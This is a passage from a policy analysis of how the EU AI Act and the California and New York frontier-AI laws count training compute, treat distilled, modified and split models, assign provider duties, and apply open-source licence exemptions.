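| Law | Threshold | Later training and synthetic data | Distilled models |
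|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Unclear on fine-tuning; no mention of synthetic data | No special rule |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 and $100 million | Separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model; no mention of synthetic data | No special rule |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count; no mention of synthetic data | No special rule |
| RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | 10^26 and $100 million | No mention in the definition | Covered if the teacher is covered and the compute cost is above $5 million |
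| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | 10^26 | Follows California | No special rule |

These American laws refer to "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. Read literally, the Act would not count integer operations used in training, although the Commission's instruction to count all operations equally might cover them. The difference is mostly theoretical, because developers train large models in floating-point formats.

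SB 1047 had a second threshold for developers that started from a model the bill already covered, as Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) note in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. That threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million of fine-tuning. Under SB 53's simpler rule, a developer adds the compute used in the original training run to the compute used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This removes the uncertainty about fine-tuning in President Biden's order.

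SB 53 does not mention the computation used to generate training data, and it does not settle whether that computation counts. If every figure in the student–teacher example were ten times larger, training the student would take 6 × 10^25 operations and generating its data would take 8 × 10^25, for a total of 1.4 × 10^26 under the EU's method. A developer in California could argue that only the 6 × 10^25 counts, because generating text with a teacher that is already trained is not part of the student's training run. The state could reply that the developer used all of that computation to train the student.

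New York's legislature came closer to dealing with distillation. Under the bill it passed in 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its compute cost exceeded $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) explains that distillation included training a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar capabilities. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a similar rule for Europe.

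This clause was in the text that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, but it seems to have been dropped before the law could take effect. The amendment she signed in March 2026, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original article. The new definition, as summarised in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations and has no distillation clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that the final version follows California on which models it covers.

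The dropped clause would have made it unnecessary to count the student model's operations, but some companies that distilled models would still have escaped the law's duties. Those duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for frontier models. A company that distilled a competitor's frontier model for $6 million would have produced a frontier model without becoming a "large developer". The clause was therefore better suited to large companies distilling their own models than to the disputes between American and Chinese developers.

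The $5 million limit would also have covered fewer models as computation became cheaper. At Jack Clark's estimate of $7–10 million for 10^25 FLOP, training the student in the original example would cost about $4–6 million, so the student might already have been below the limit. The teacher in that example would not have triggered the clause, because its 3.6 × 10^25 operations are below 10^26.

### Counting everything a project uses

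Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for accounting standards. The first is that a developer should count all the computation it uses in a project, including training a teacher model, preparing data, and training versions of the model it later abandons. They think a developer that wants its reported compute to look low will move as much work as it can into whatever activities the rules exempt.

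Schreier and his two co-authors contrast this with 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. The forum recommended leaving out abandoned versions and repeated calculations. Both sides have an interest in the rules. The forum's members would have to comply with them, while Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI and also funds his co-authors.

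Like the forum, the Commission does not count repeated calculations. To save memory, a developer may delete intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. If it repeats every prediction step in full, it performs about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The student's own training would then count as 8 × 10^24 FLOP under the principles and 6 × 10^24 under the EU's rules. The extra operations do not improve the student, so the Commission's choice seems right if compute is meant to indicate capability.

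Casper and colleagues exempt models and data that others have released openly, because a developer often cannot find out how much computation went into them and because everyone else can use them too. To prevent abuse, they suggest that a developer still count resources it released itself within about six months before starting the new model. The table applies both sets of rules to the student, assuming a teacher trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and leaving out repeated calculations.

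| Source of the teacher and the synthetic data | EU guidelines | *Practical Principles* |
|---|---|---|
| Company trains its own teacher and keeps the data private | 1.4 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Company trains its own teacher and publishes the data | 6 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Company downloads another developer's open teacher and keeps the data private | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Company downloads another developer's open teacher and publishes the data | 6 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
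| Company downloads synthetic data that another developer has released | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |

Under the principles, a company counts the compute it used to generate data even if it publishes the data, because it still did the work. This is clearly better than the EU's rule, and the Commission could adopt it without counting teacher models. It would only have to limit its exemption for public data to data that someone else generated.

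Counting the teacher's training compute is more questionable. Any student of this teacher, however small, would start with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A one-billion-parameter student that runs on a phone would exceed the EU's threshold, although it might be far less capable than the teacher. A company that made ten students from one teacher would count the teacher's training ten times. Casper and colleagues recognise that closely related models are a problem and suggest that lawmakers might regulate developers or families of models instead, but they leave the details to others.

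Their main real example has a similar difficulty. They point out that DeepSeek reported a cost of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 and left out the cost of R1, the reasoning model that served as its teacher. But DeepSeek built the R1 it released on V3's base model. If the teacher was made the same way, much of its computation was the pre-training run that DeepSeek had already included, and adding the teacher's full total would count that run twice.

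Casper and colleagues also want to exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to do less of it. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a report that auditors could check. The Commission exempts tests that only diagnose a model but counts safety training, because the training updates the model's parameters. Safety training usually uses too little compute to move a model across the threshold, and exempting it would require someone to decide whether it had also made the model more useful.

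These reports would list what the developer counted, estimated and left out. The EU already requires something similar from providers that cross the threshold, who must describe how they estimated their compute when they notify the Commission. A provider that estimates its compute at just below the threshold sends no notification, although its count is the one most worth checking. The AI Office can ask for that provider's technical documentation, which must cover the computing resources used, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But the Office first has to suspect that something is wrong.

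Another principle is that a law should have separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger its duties. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required a model to exceed both, so a developer could avoid those duties by keeping either one low. Casper and colleagues observe that text written by people is expensive but needs no computation, while text written by models is cheap but needs a great deal. If the company in the example paid people to write its trillion tokens, its total compute would fall to 6 × 10^24 FLOP and its costs would rise sharply. A cost threshold might catch that if the standard counts payments for data. The paper's definition of development excludes human labour, so the standard would need to clarify whether such payments count.

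Finally, Casper and colleagues want regulators to revise thresholds and accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months. The EU has no such schedule. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the 10^25 threshold and that it had not committed to doing so. By May, the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review".

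The Commission could change the counting rules more easily than the threshold, because it can amend its guidelines without a delegated act. The effect could be just as large. If the company trains its own teacher and publishes the data, the same student counts as 6 × 10^24 FLOP under the current guidelines and 5 × 10^25 FLOP under the principles, a difference of more than eightfold.

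## Deciding which model and which company a rule covers

A rule based on training compute must identify which model's compute to count and which company has the resulting duties, but training can be split between models or companies. One company can stop training just below a threshold and pass the model to another that continues training it. A developer can also sell two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP that work together instead of building one of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act barely addresses such cases, so most of the EU's answers come from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines.

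### Where a model begins and ends

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's development, even after release. A company therefore can't release a model, give it several months of reasoning training and present the result as a new model with a separate compute total.

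The Commission had considered defining a model more narrowly. Under the AI Office's April 2025 working paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a provider's further work on its own model could create a "distinct" model. For the upper tier, the AI Office would have presumed this once the work took more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The provider would then have had to assess the new model's risks separately, whereas under the July text it assesses one model continuously.

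The Commission chose a broad definition of a model because distillation, compression and merging blur the boundaries between models, but the definition doesn't make clear whether a student distilled from its provider's own teacher is a later stage of the teacher or a new model. If it is a later stage, every small student of a systemic-risk teacher is in the upper tier, however little compute its own training used. If it is a new model, it has its own compute total. The counting rules don't settle the question, because they exempt the teacher's training compute in either case. A student with a large pre-training run of its own probably counts as new.

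### When another company modifies the model

Under the AI Act, a company can modify someone else's model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when that makes the company a provider. According to the European Commission, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 10^24 FLOP.

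In the lower tier, the new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

It isn't always clear who modified a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model with the customer's data while the parameters stay on the developer's computers. The Commission says that control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. A customer's fine-tuning could therefore count as the developer's work and add to the developer's compute total.

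The one-third threshold rises with the compute used to train the original model. The Commission's reason is that training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat large and small models unequally. That is true of routine fine-tuning. But if the original was trained with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^26, and a modifier could use 3 × 10^26, thirty times the compute that puts a whole model into the upper tier, without reaching it.

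A modifier may not know how much compute went into the original. If it can't estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold:

| Original model | Line if its compute is known | Line if its compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model trained with 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Other general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

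In these examples, the threshold is ten or ninety times lower for a modifier that doesn't know the original model's compute. This gives modifiers a good reason to find out, but it penalises them when the original provider keeps the figure secret. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the April and July texts by the law firm Orrick, suggests that original providers will need to consider adding licence terms that cover modifications. Such terms could also require the provider to disclose its compute.

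### The gap just below one-third

Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an independent company that knows this figure modifies it with 2.9 × 10^24. The modification is just under a third of the original compute. The finished model's total is:

9 × 10^24 + 2.9 × 10^24 = 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP

The modified model's total training compute is over the threshold, since the counting rules include the compute used to train the parameters a developer starts from. But it is unclear who has to notify the Commission. The original developer stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an independent company's later work does not count as part of the original model's lifecycle. The company that modified the model did not change it enough to count as a provider.

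If training the original model took X FLOP, a modification using just under a third as much compute brings the total to just under 4X/3. That exceeds 10^25 whenever X is above 7.5 × 10^24, so the gap affects original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, is in this range.

By this arithmetic the total stays below about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, but it could go higher if the modifier generates training data. When the original model is outside the upper tier, the one-third test seems to count only computation that directly updates the parameters. A modifier could use another 4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private data, which would raise the model's cumulative total to 1.59 × 10^25, and the amount counted for the test would still be 2.9 × 10^24.

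One-third is only an indication of a "significant change", so the Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider if the modification made the model much more capable. The cumulative total would then put the model in the upper tier. Smaller modifications can have large effects. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero greatly improved the model's mathematics with only about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. If the modification changed little, the gap matters less, because the result is about as dangerous as a model that the presumption already left out.

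A modifier has to judge the change for itself, but the European Commission has given it a reason to consider only how much compute it used. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A modifier that used 32 percent could reasonably rely on that sentence to conclude that it is not a provider.

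The Commission could also designate the modified model, but someone would have to count as its provider and take on the duties. The evidence for designating the model would overlap with the evidence for deciding who its provider is. If the modified model matches the most advanced models and the original did not, the modification was probably a significant change. If the original already matched them, the Commission could designate the original. Either way, the Commission would first have to find out about a model that nobody was clearly obliged to report.

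The April working paper would have covered the example automatically. The AI Office proposed to presume that a modifier was the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original model's training compute was below 10^25 FLOP, the original and the modification together exceeded that threshold, and the modifier knew or should have known the original model's compute. It reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed the modified model's systemic risks. The July guidelines contain no such presumption.

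The proposal was flawed because it set no minimum size for the modification. A company that added 2 × 10^23 FLOP to a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24, an increase of 2 percent, would have had to do a new risk assessment for the whole model. The Commission could restore the combined total but require the modification to use at least, say, a tenth of the original model's compute. That would cover the worked example and exclude most routine fine-tuning.

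Successive modifications may each fall below the one-third threshold but exceed it together, as when a modifier uses 20 percent of the original compute in spring and another 20 percent in autumn. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises modifiers to track successive changes in case they add up to a new model, because the Commission emphasises responsibility over a model's whole life. If several companies modify a model in turn, it is also unclear whether each should compare its compute with that of the first model or the one it received. If each uses just under a third of the compute used for the model it receives, a model that starts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP reaches about 2.1 × 10^25 after three modifications.

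These cases may be mostly hypothetical so far. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* said that no publicly available model met the AI Office's proposed modification thresholds. The Commission likewise describes its one-third criterion as primarily forward-looking. The rapid growth of reasoning training makes large modifications more likely, at least by companies that can afford them.

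### California's two approaches

SB 1047 set a fixed fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. A company that crossed it by modifying a covered model became responsible for a new covered model. If the modification stayed below the threshold, the result was a "derivative", and the original developer kept certain duties for it.

The fixed line was also stricter for very large models. 3 × 10^25 operations is 30 percent of the compute for an original trained with 10^26, close to the EU's one-third, but only 3 percent for one trained with 10^27. Developers could more easily tell whether they had crossed the line, because they needed to know only their own operation count and costs. But the line applied only to models the bill already covered, so it didn't apply to modified versions of an original trained with just under 10^26 operations.

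SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run together with that used for later modifications. If every figure in the worked example were ten times larger, the modified model would total 1.19 × 10^26 operations and be a frontier model under the law. It is less certain that the modifier would be a "frontier developer", because the statute defines that term by the computing power a person has used or intends to use, and the modifier would have used only 2.9 × 10^25 operations. The state could argue that, under the rule for counting operations, the original run is attributed to whoever builds on it.

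| Rule | Result for the worked example (American figures are ten times larger) |
|---|---|
| AI Office working paper, April 2025 | Covers the modifier, if it should know the original figure |
| Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Cover the modifier only if the change is significant |
| SB 1047 | Fine-tuning rule does not apply, because the original is not a covered model |
| SB 53 | Covers the model, but the modifier's status is uncertain |

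### Which company is responsible

In the EU, a company that hires a contractor to build a model and sells the model under its own name is the provider, so the provider's duties don't pass to the contractor. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's website also remains the provider.

Brand names matter less for models than for AI systems, which are the finished products built on models. A company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system can take on the provider's duties for that reason alone. The definition of a model's provider, however, also requires the company to have developed the model or had it developed, so a company that only relabels another's model does not seem to count as its provider.

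When a consortium develops a model, the European Commission says that the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. The threshold applies to the model's total training compute, so dividing the work among members does not reduce the count. If ten members each contribute 2 × 10^24 FLOP to one training run, the total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. However, the choice of coordinator could affect the maximum fine, which is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion, but €15 million for a small non-profit coordinator, unless the Commission can attribute the members' turnover to the non-profit.

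California's SB 53 addresses company structure more directly, because its heavier duties depend on a $500 million revenue test. The test combines the developer's revenue from the previous calendar year with that of its affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner. A laboratory that earns $20 million a year therefore counts as large if it belongs to a company earning $5 billion, and moving it into a separate subsidiary would not change that. A big investor without control is not an affiliate, so an independent laboratory could spend billions of dollars of an investor's money on training and still be below the revenue threshold.

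The affiliate test combines affiliated companies' revenue but not their computation. If a parent company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and its subsidiary added 2.9 × 10^25, each might argue that it had not itself used enough to be a frontier developer. The EU handles this more simply by treating work that a subsidiary does on the original provider's behalf as part of the same model's development, so the provider can't use the subsidiary to keep computation out of the total. The Commission would still have to show on whose behalf the subsidiary acted.

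### Models used only inside a company

Even if a company doesn't sell access to its model, the European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market when the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. For example, this would include a bank that ran its own general-purpose model to decide on European loan applications.

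Recital 97 of the AI Act, which the AI Office quotes in its working paper, exempts models used for purely internal processes that meet neither condition, but adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could cover a powerful model that is never released. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a recital cannot easily override that definition. If the definition prevails, a company could use its best model for research indefinitely without taking on the obligations, which fits Ord's view that oversight starts when a model reaches the EU market.

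The harder case is Harned's hypothetical, in which a company sells a distilled student model in Europe but uses the teacher model only internally. The Commission's examples don't settle whether the teacher is covered. A regulator could argue that the teacher was essential for providing the student, since the student learned from its outputs. The company would reply that distillation is development work and that the finished student runs without the teacher. The argument for covering the teacher is stronger if the company still uses it to produce updates or to check the student's answers to customers.

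The duty to notify the Commission can arise before training is complete, so it gives some earlier warning of models that a company intends to sell in Europe, but little warning of those it plans to keep for research.

### Models excluded from the EU market

A developer outside the EU may sell its model to another foreign company, which builds it into a product and offers that product in the EU. The European Commission then treats the model as on the EU market, and the original developer is normally its provider. If the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products, the company that built the product becomes the model's provider instead.

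This stops the model from reaching Europe with nobody responsible for it, but it can also give the duties to a company that cannot perform them. Suppose an American software firm rents access to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and puts it into an accounting program. If the developer has excluded Europe and the firm sells the program there anyway, the firm must provide technical documentation, summarise the training data and assess systemic risks, though it may not have the parameters, the training records or even the compute total.

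A careful firm would choose another model or keep the program out of Europe, as the developer asked, but a careless one might not realise that it had become a provider. A developer would also have trouble claiming that it had unequivocally excluded the EU if its contracts did so but it helped customers launch products there.

The European Commission has taken a similar view of disclaimers in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid high-risk status merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote those uses.

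### Assessing split systems as a whole

The same draft covers companies that split one product into several parts. High-risk status depends on a system's purpose, such as choosing job applicants, so a company might try to avoid it by giving each part a modest task. One program could extract facts from CVs, another could compare them with the job description, and a third could rank the applicants. On its own, the first program might seem to be a simple clerical tool.

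Under the draft, regulators would assess the combination as one system if its joint purpose or outputs materially influence a decision about a person. Mondaq reports that the Commission included this approach to prevent circumvention, and that it also covers AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) gives the example of agents that supply data to a separate decision-making system. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons calls this particularly helpful as such agents become more common.

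The software industry association BSA objects to how the draft treats suppliers whose customers change or combine their systems. It argues that classification should depend on a system's intended purpose, not on how other companies later reconfigure it. Otherwise, a supplier could share responsibility for a change it had no part in and could not see. The objection is weaker when one company designs all the parts to work together.

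The Commission does not seem to have finalised the draft guidelines. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which covers developments up to 24 November, reports other work on the high-risk rules but not the adoption of these guidelines. Even the final version will not be binding, and the duties for uses such as recruitment start only in December 2027.

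The Commission could apply the same principle to models that several companies train in succession. Article 51 does not require that one company did all the computation it counts. Assessing the finished model as a whole, much as the April working paper proposed, would put the model in the worked example over the threshold. The Commission could make this change in its guidelines, although a court might disagree about who the provider is.

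The principle would be harder to apply to models that stay separate but work together. If a developer merges two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP into one set of parameters, the Commission's rules count the training compute of both, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. If the developer keeps them separate and uses a program to send each question to whichever model suits it better, each model stays below the threshold, though customers might hardly notice the difference.

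Adding the totals in every such case would produce strange results. Two models trained on the same material are less capable than one model trained with twice the compute, and a small firm could exceed the threshold by linking several downloaded models without training anything. The Act also distinguishes models from the systems built with them and applies its compute threshold only to models. High-risk rules can combine the parts of a recruitment tool because the parts share a purpose, but training compute does not show whether two models work together.

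A narrower rule could add the totals only when one provider, together with its affiliates, trains the models to work together and offers them as one product. That would deal with deliberate splitting and largely meet BSA's objection, because the responsible company would know about all the parts. It would still overstate the capability of some combinations, but the provider could contest the presumption with test results for the whole product. The Commission would probably need a delegated act, or an amendment to the Act itself, because "a model" is hard to read as meaning several.

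## Exemptions for models released under open-source licences

The AI Act exempts the provider of a general-purpose model from some duties if it releases the model for free under a qualifying open-source licence. The exemption depends on the terms of release, so two releases of the same parameters can carry different duties if their licences differ.

### What the exemption removes

The exemption lifts the duties to document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it. It also frees a provider outside the EU from appointing a representative there, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. The provider must still adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data, because the model's parameters reveal little about that data.

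The open-source exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, so the licence makes no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The licence does matter for the 70-billion-parameter version, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP if Meta trained it on the same 15 trillion tokens.

### The Commission's tests

The licence must give everyone four rights, and it fails if one is missing. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets them as follows:

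- **Access:** anyone can obtain the model without paying. The provider may verify users for safety reasons but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.
- **Use:** the provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use of the model or charge for it.
- **Modification:** anyone can change the model freely.
- **Distribution:** anyone can pass on the original or a changed version. The licence may require them to credit the developer or to share the model on the same terms.

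The provider must also not make money from access to the model. The Commission interprets this broadly. A compulsory support contract counts as monetisation, as does offering the model only on a website that charges users or shows them paid advertisements. The provider may still sell optional services, including premium versions with extra features.

Under the guidelines, collecting users' personal data counts too, unless the provider uses it strictly for the model's security. Recital 103, part of the Act's explanatory text, is more lenient because it also accepts personal data used to improve compatibility or interoperability. A provider that asked downloaders for contact details to help fix compatibility problems might therefore satisfy the recital but not the guidelines.

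The recital makes an exception for transactions between microenterprises, which under EU law have fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets. A five-person company could charge another five-person company for its model without losing the exemption, but the same sale to a bank would count as monetisation. The Commission doesn't say whether a single sale to a bank would end the exemption for everyone else's copies.

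The information on architecture and use that a provider publishes with the model's parameters must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a business needs to integrate it. An exempt provider therefore still has to write some documentation, but it can leave out how it trained and tested the model.

### Four licences

| Licence | Main condition | Result under the guidelines |
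|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Keep the copyright and licence notices | Passes |
| Llama 3.1 | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Fails |
| Research-only | No commercial use | Fails |
| Safety-restricted | No use for listed harmful purposes | Unclear |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. A provider that releases a model under it meets the exemption's licence requirement but can still lose the exemption by charging for access or failing to publish the required information.

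Meta's user limit applies only to companies that were already that large when it released the model, so it affects very few. The licence still doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption, because the Commission gives user-scale limits as an example of a disqualifying restriction. Meta's terms for Llama 4 fail more obviously, because they deny individuals and companies based in the EU the rights to use and modify the models. Neither failure has immediate consequences, because Meta released these models before 2 August 2025, and providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

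A research-only licence fails even if the developer is a university with no interest in profit.

Licences with safety restrictions are harder to classify because the guidelines support two different answers. In one paragraph, the Commission says that licences may restrict use only to ensure credit and distribution on comparable terms. Four paragraphs later, it accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory.

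The second passage is probably meant as an exception to the first. On that reading, a licence could ban designing weapons with the model. A ban on all medical uses would be hard to defend, because many of them are harmless. A ban on using the model's output to train competing models, which Meta included in its Llama 2 licence, would not be allowed, because it protects the provider's business. A court might reject even the weapons ban, since Recital 102, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102* page, describes users who can "freely" use the model.

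### How providers can misapply the exemption

The simplest mistake is to call a restricted model "open source" and assume that the exemption applies. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes this as "open-washing", in which a company benefits from the label but gives other developers little they can use. The company might withhold documentation, restrict the licence or require people to fill in a form before downloading the model. The paper attributes the problem to the Act's lack of a definition of a free and open-source licence. The Commission's guidelines, published a month later, filled much of that gap. The paper mostly offers predictions rather than evidence, and it acknowledges that researchers had so far documented little avoidance of the Act.

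There is better evidence that developers use the "open source" label loosely. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) cites work by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, who examined more than 45 generative AI systems in 2024. They found that many systems described as open source were "open weight" at best, meaning their developers had published the parameters but withheld information about the training data.

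Developers may also misjudge the exemption out of ignorance. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than four million description pages on Hugging Face and found only 1,394 that referred to the Act. They suspect that some publishers don't mention the Act because they believe the exemption covers them. That belief would often be wrong, since an earlier study they cite found that only 37.8 percent of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form. Without a licence, other people have no general permission under copyright law to modify or redistribute a model.

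These figures don't measure how many providers wrongly rely on the exemption. A developer may state its licence in ordinary text, and many models on the site are too small or too lightly modified to give their makers a provider's duties.

**Dual licensing** means offering one model on two sets of terms. The Commission treats a model that is free for academics but costs money for businesses as monetised. It is less clear whether an older arrangement from the software industry also counts. In that arrangement, a company lets everyone, including businesses, use its model for free if they share their modified versions on the same terms. It also sells a second licence to customers who want to keep their modifications secret. Nobody has to pay to use the model, so the second licence resembles the optional extras the Commission allows. But the customer buys legal permission, whereas the Commission's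 examples of acceptable extras are services and additional features.

A provider can charge for hosting a model and keep the exemption if people can also download the model and run it elsewhere. The model loses the exemption if it works only with a paid service, for instance because the provider reserves necessary software for subscribers.

A very large model can have a similar effect without any such condition. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 2 terabytes of memory, or 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most users would have to pay somebody to host it. Yew and colleagues say that releasing a model that is prohibitively expensive to run may be a form of open-washing. Such a model would probably qualify for the exemption under the guidelines, because the provider's competitors could host it too.

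Licences can differ within a model family, which can mislead customers who assume that the same terms apply to every model. Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen-2.5 under Apache 2.0, but it limited the 72-billion-parameter version to 100 million monthly users and the 3-billion-parameter version to research. Even the 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 18 trillion tokens, took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to meet the Commission's test for a general-purpose model. The exemption could therefore cover the 7-billion-parameter model but not the 3-billion or 72-billion-parameter models.

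A provider may also tighten the licence of a model it has already released. Apache 2.0 grants permanent rights, so people can keep using the old version, but the new version no longer qualifies for the exemption. Because a provider's later work counts as part of the same model, the provider might now also have to document the original pre-training run. It may not have kept the records if it relied on the exemption at the time.

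### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that people be able to study, use, modify and share a system. To make study possible, the developer must publish the system's code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not publish data it has no right to share.

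The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open-source AI is stricter than the EU's test. Mistral released its Mixtral model under Apache 2.0, which satisfies the European Commission's conditions on the licence, but the OSI concluded that Mixtral did not meet its definition. The OSI also requires that people can use a system for any purpose without asking permission, so a licence with safety restrictions fails its definition even if the Commission accepts the restrictions.

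In *Open source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 criticises the EU's approach as minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model. It names Llama and Mistral 7B-Instruct as supposedly open models with restrictive terms. Llama's terms are restrictive, but Mistral released 7B-Instruct under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so the valid complaint about that model is the lack of access to its training data.

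The AI Act covers training data separately, by requiring every provider to publish a summary of it. A provider that omits the summary breaks the law but does not lose its exemption from the other duties as a result. The summary also contains far less than someone would need to rebuild the model.

Adopting the OSI's definition would make open-washing harder, but it would exclude many models that businesses can already download and adapt. Regulators would also have to judge whether developers had described their training data in enough detail, which is more difficult than reading a licence. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (November 2026) still found no single accepted definition of an "open" model.

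### Whether the licence should decide

Supporters of the exemption argue that free models help research and the European economy, and that publishing a model already makes it transparent. While the EU was negotiating the Act, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a joint appeal in which open-source organisations warned of "impractical barriers" to their work. They wanted the law to state that developing components together and sharing them in public repositories would not trigger its requirements. A licence is also easier to check than compute as a legal test, because anyone can read the licence, but only the developer knows exactly how many operations were used in training.

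The Commission still requires a training-data summary for open models because their parameters don't reveal the data. This weakens the transparency argument for the exemption, since parameters also don't reveal how the provider trained the model or the results of its safety tests, and the exemption removes the duty to document both.

Critics can also point out that a provider cannot recall parameters once people have downloaded them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a notice in which the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, say they retired the models partly to prepare for the AI Act. Anyone who had saved a copy could keep using it. Providers can block abusive customers or repair safeguards on a closed model, but not on downloaded copies, whose users can also remove the safeguards through fine-tuning.

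A model released under a research-only licence is about as dangerous as the same model under Apache 2.0, because someone planning a crime will ignore the research-only condition. Yet the provider has more duties under the research-only licence. If the law is meant to address irreversible release, those duties should depend on whether the parameters are public and what the model can do.

Defenders can reply that the exemption removes paperwork but not the safety duties of the systemic-risk tier. Providers of closed models below that tier don't have to test for dangerous capabilities either, so abolishing the exemption would not make anyone test an open model before releasing it.

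This reply is good for most models but weaker for those near the 10^25 threshold. The exemption applies only to models outside the systemic-risk tier, but exempt providers need not have the technical documentation in which the AI Office could normally check their computing resources. The exemption can therefore remove the record that would show whether it applies. The Office could still send questions and test the published model, but it would have less evidence of how much compute went into training.

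One remedy would be to require developers of open-source models trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP to document them for regulators, and leave the rest of the exemption unchanged. This would cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and spare most small developers. It would require amending the Act, because the text of Article 53(2) on artificialintelligenceact.eu contains no such cut-off.

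Yew and colleagues also object that the exemption can harm competition. A large company can release a model for free to undercut smaller rivals who need to charge for theirs, and the exemption lowers its costs while it does so, because the licence test doesn't depend on company size.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

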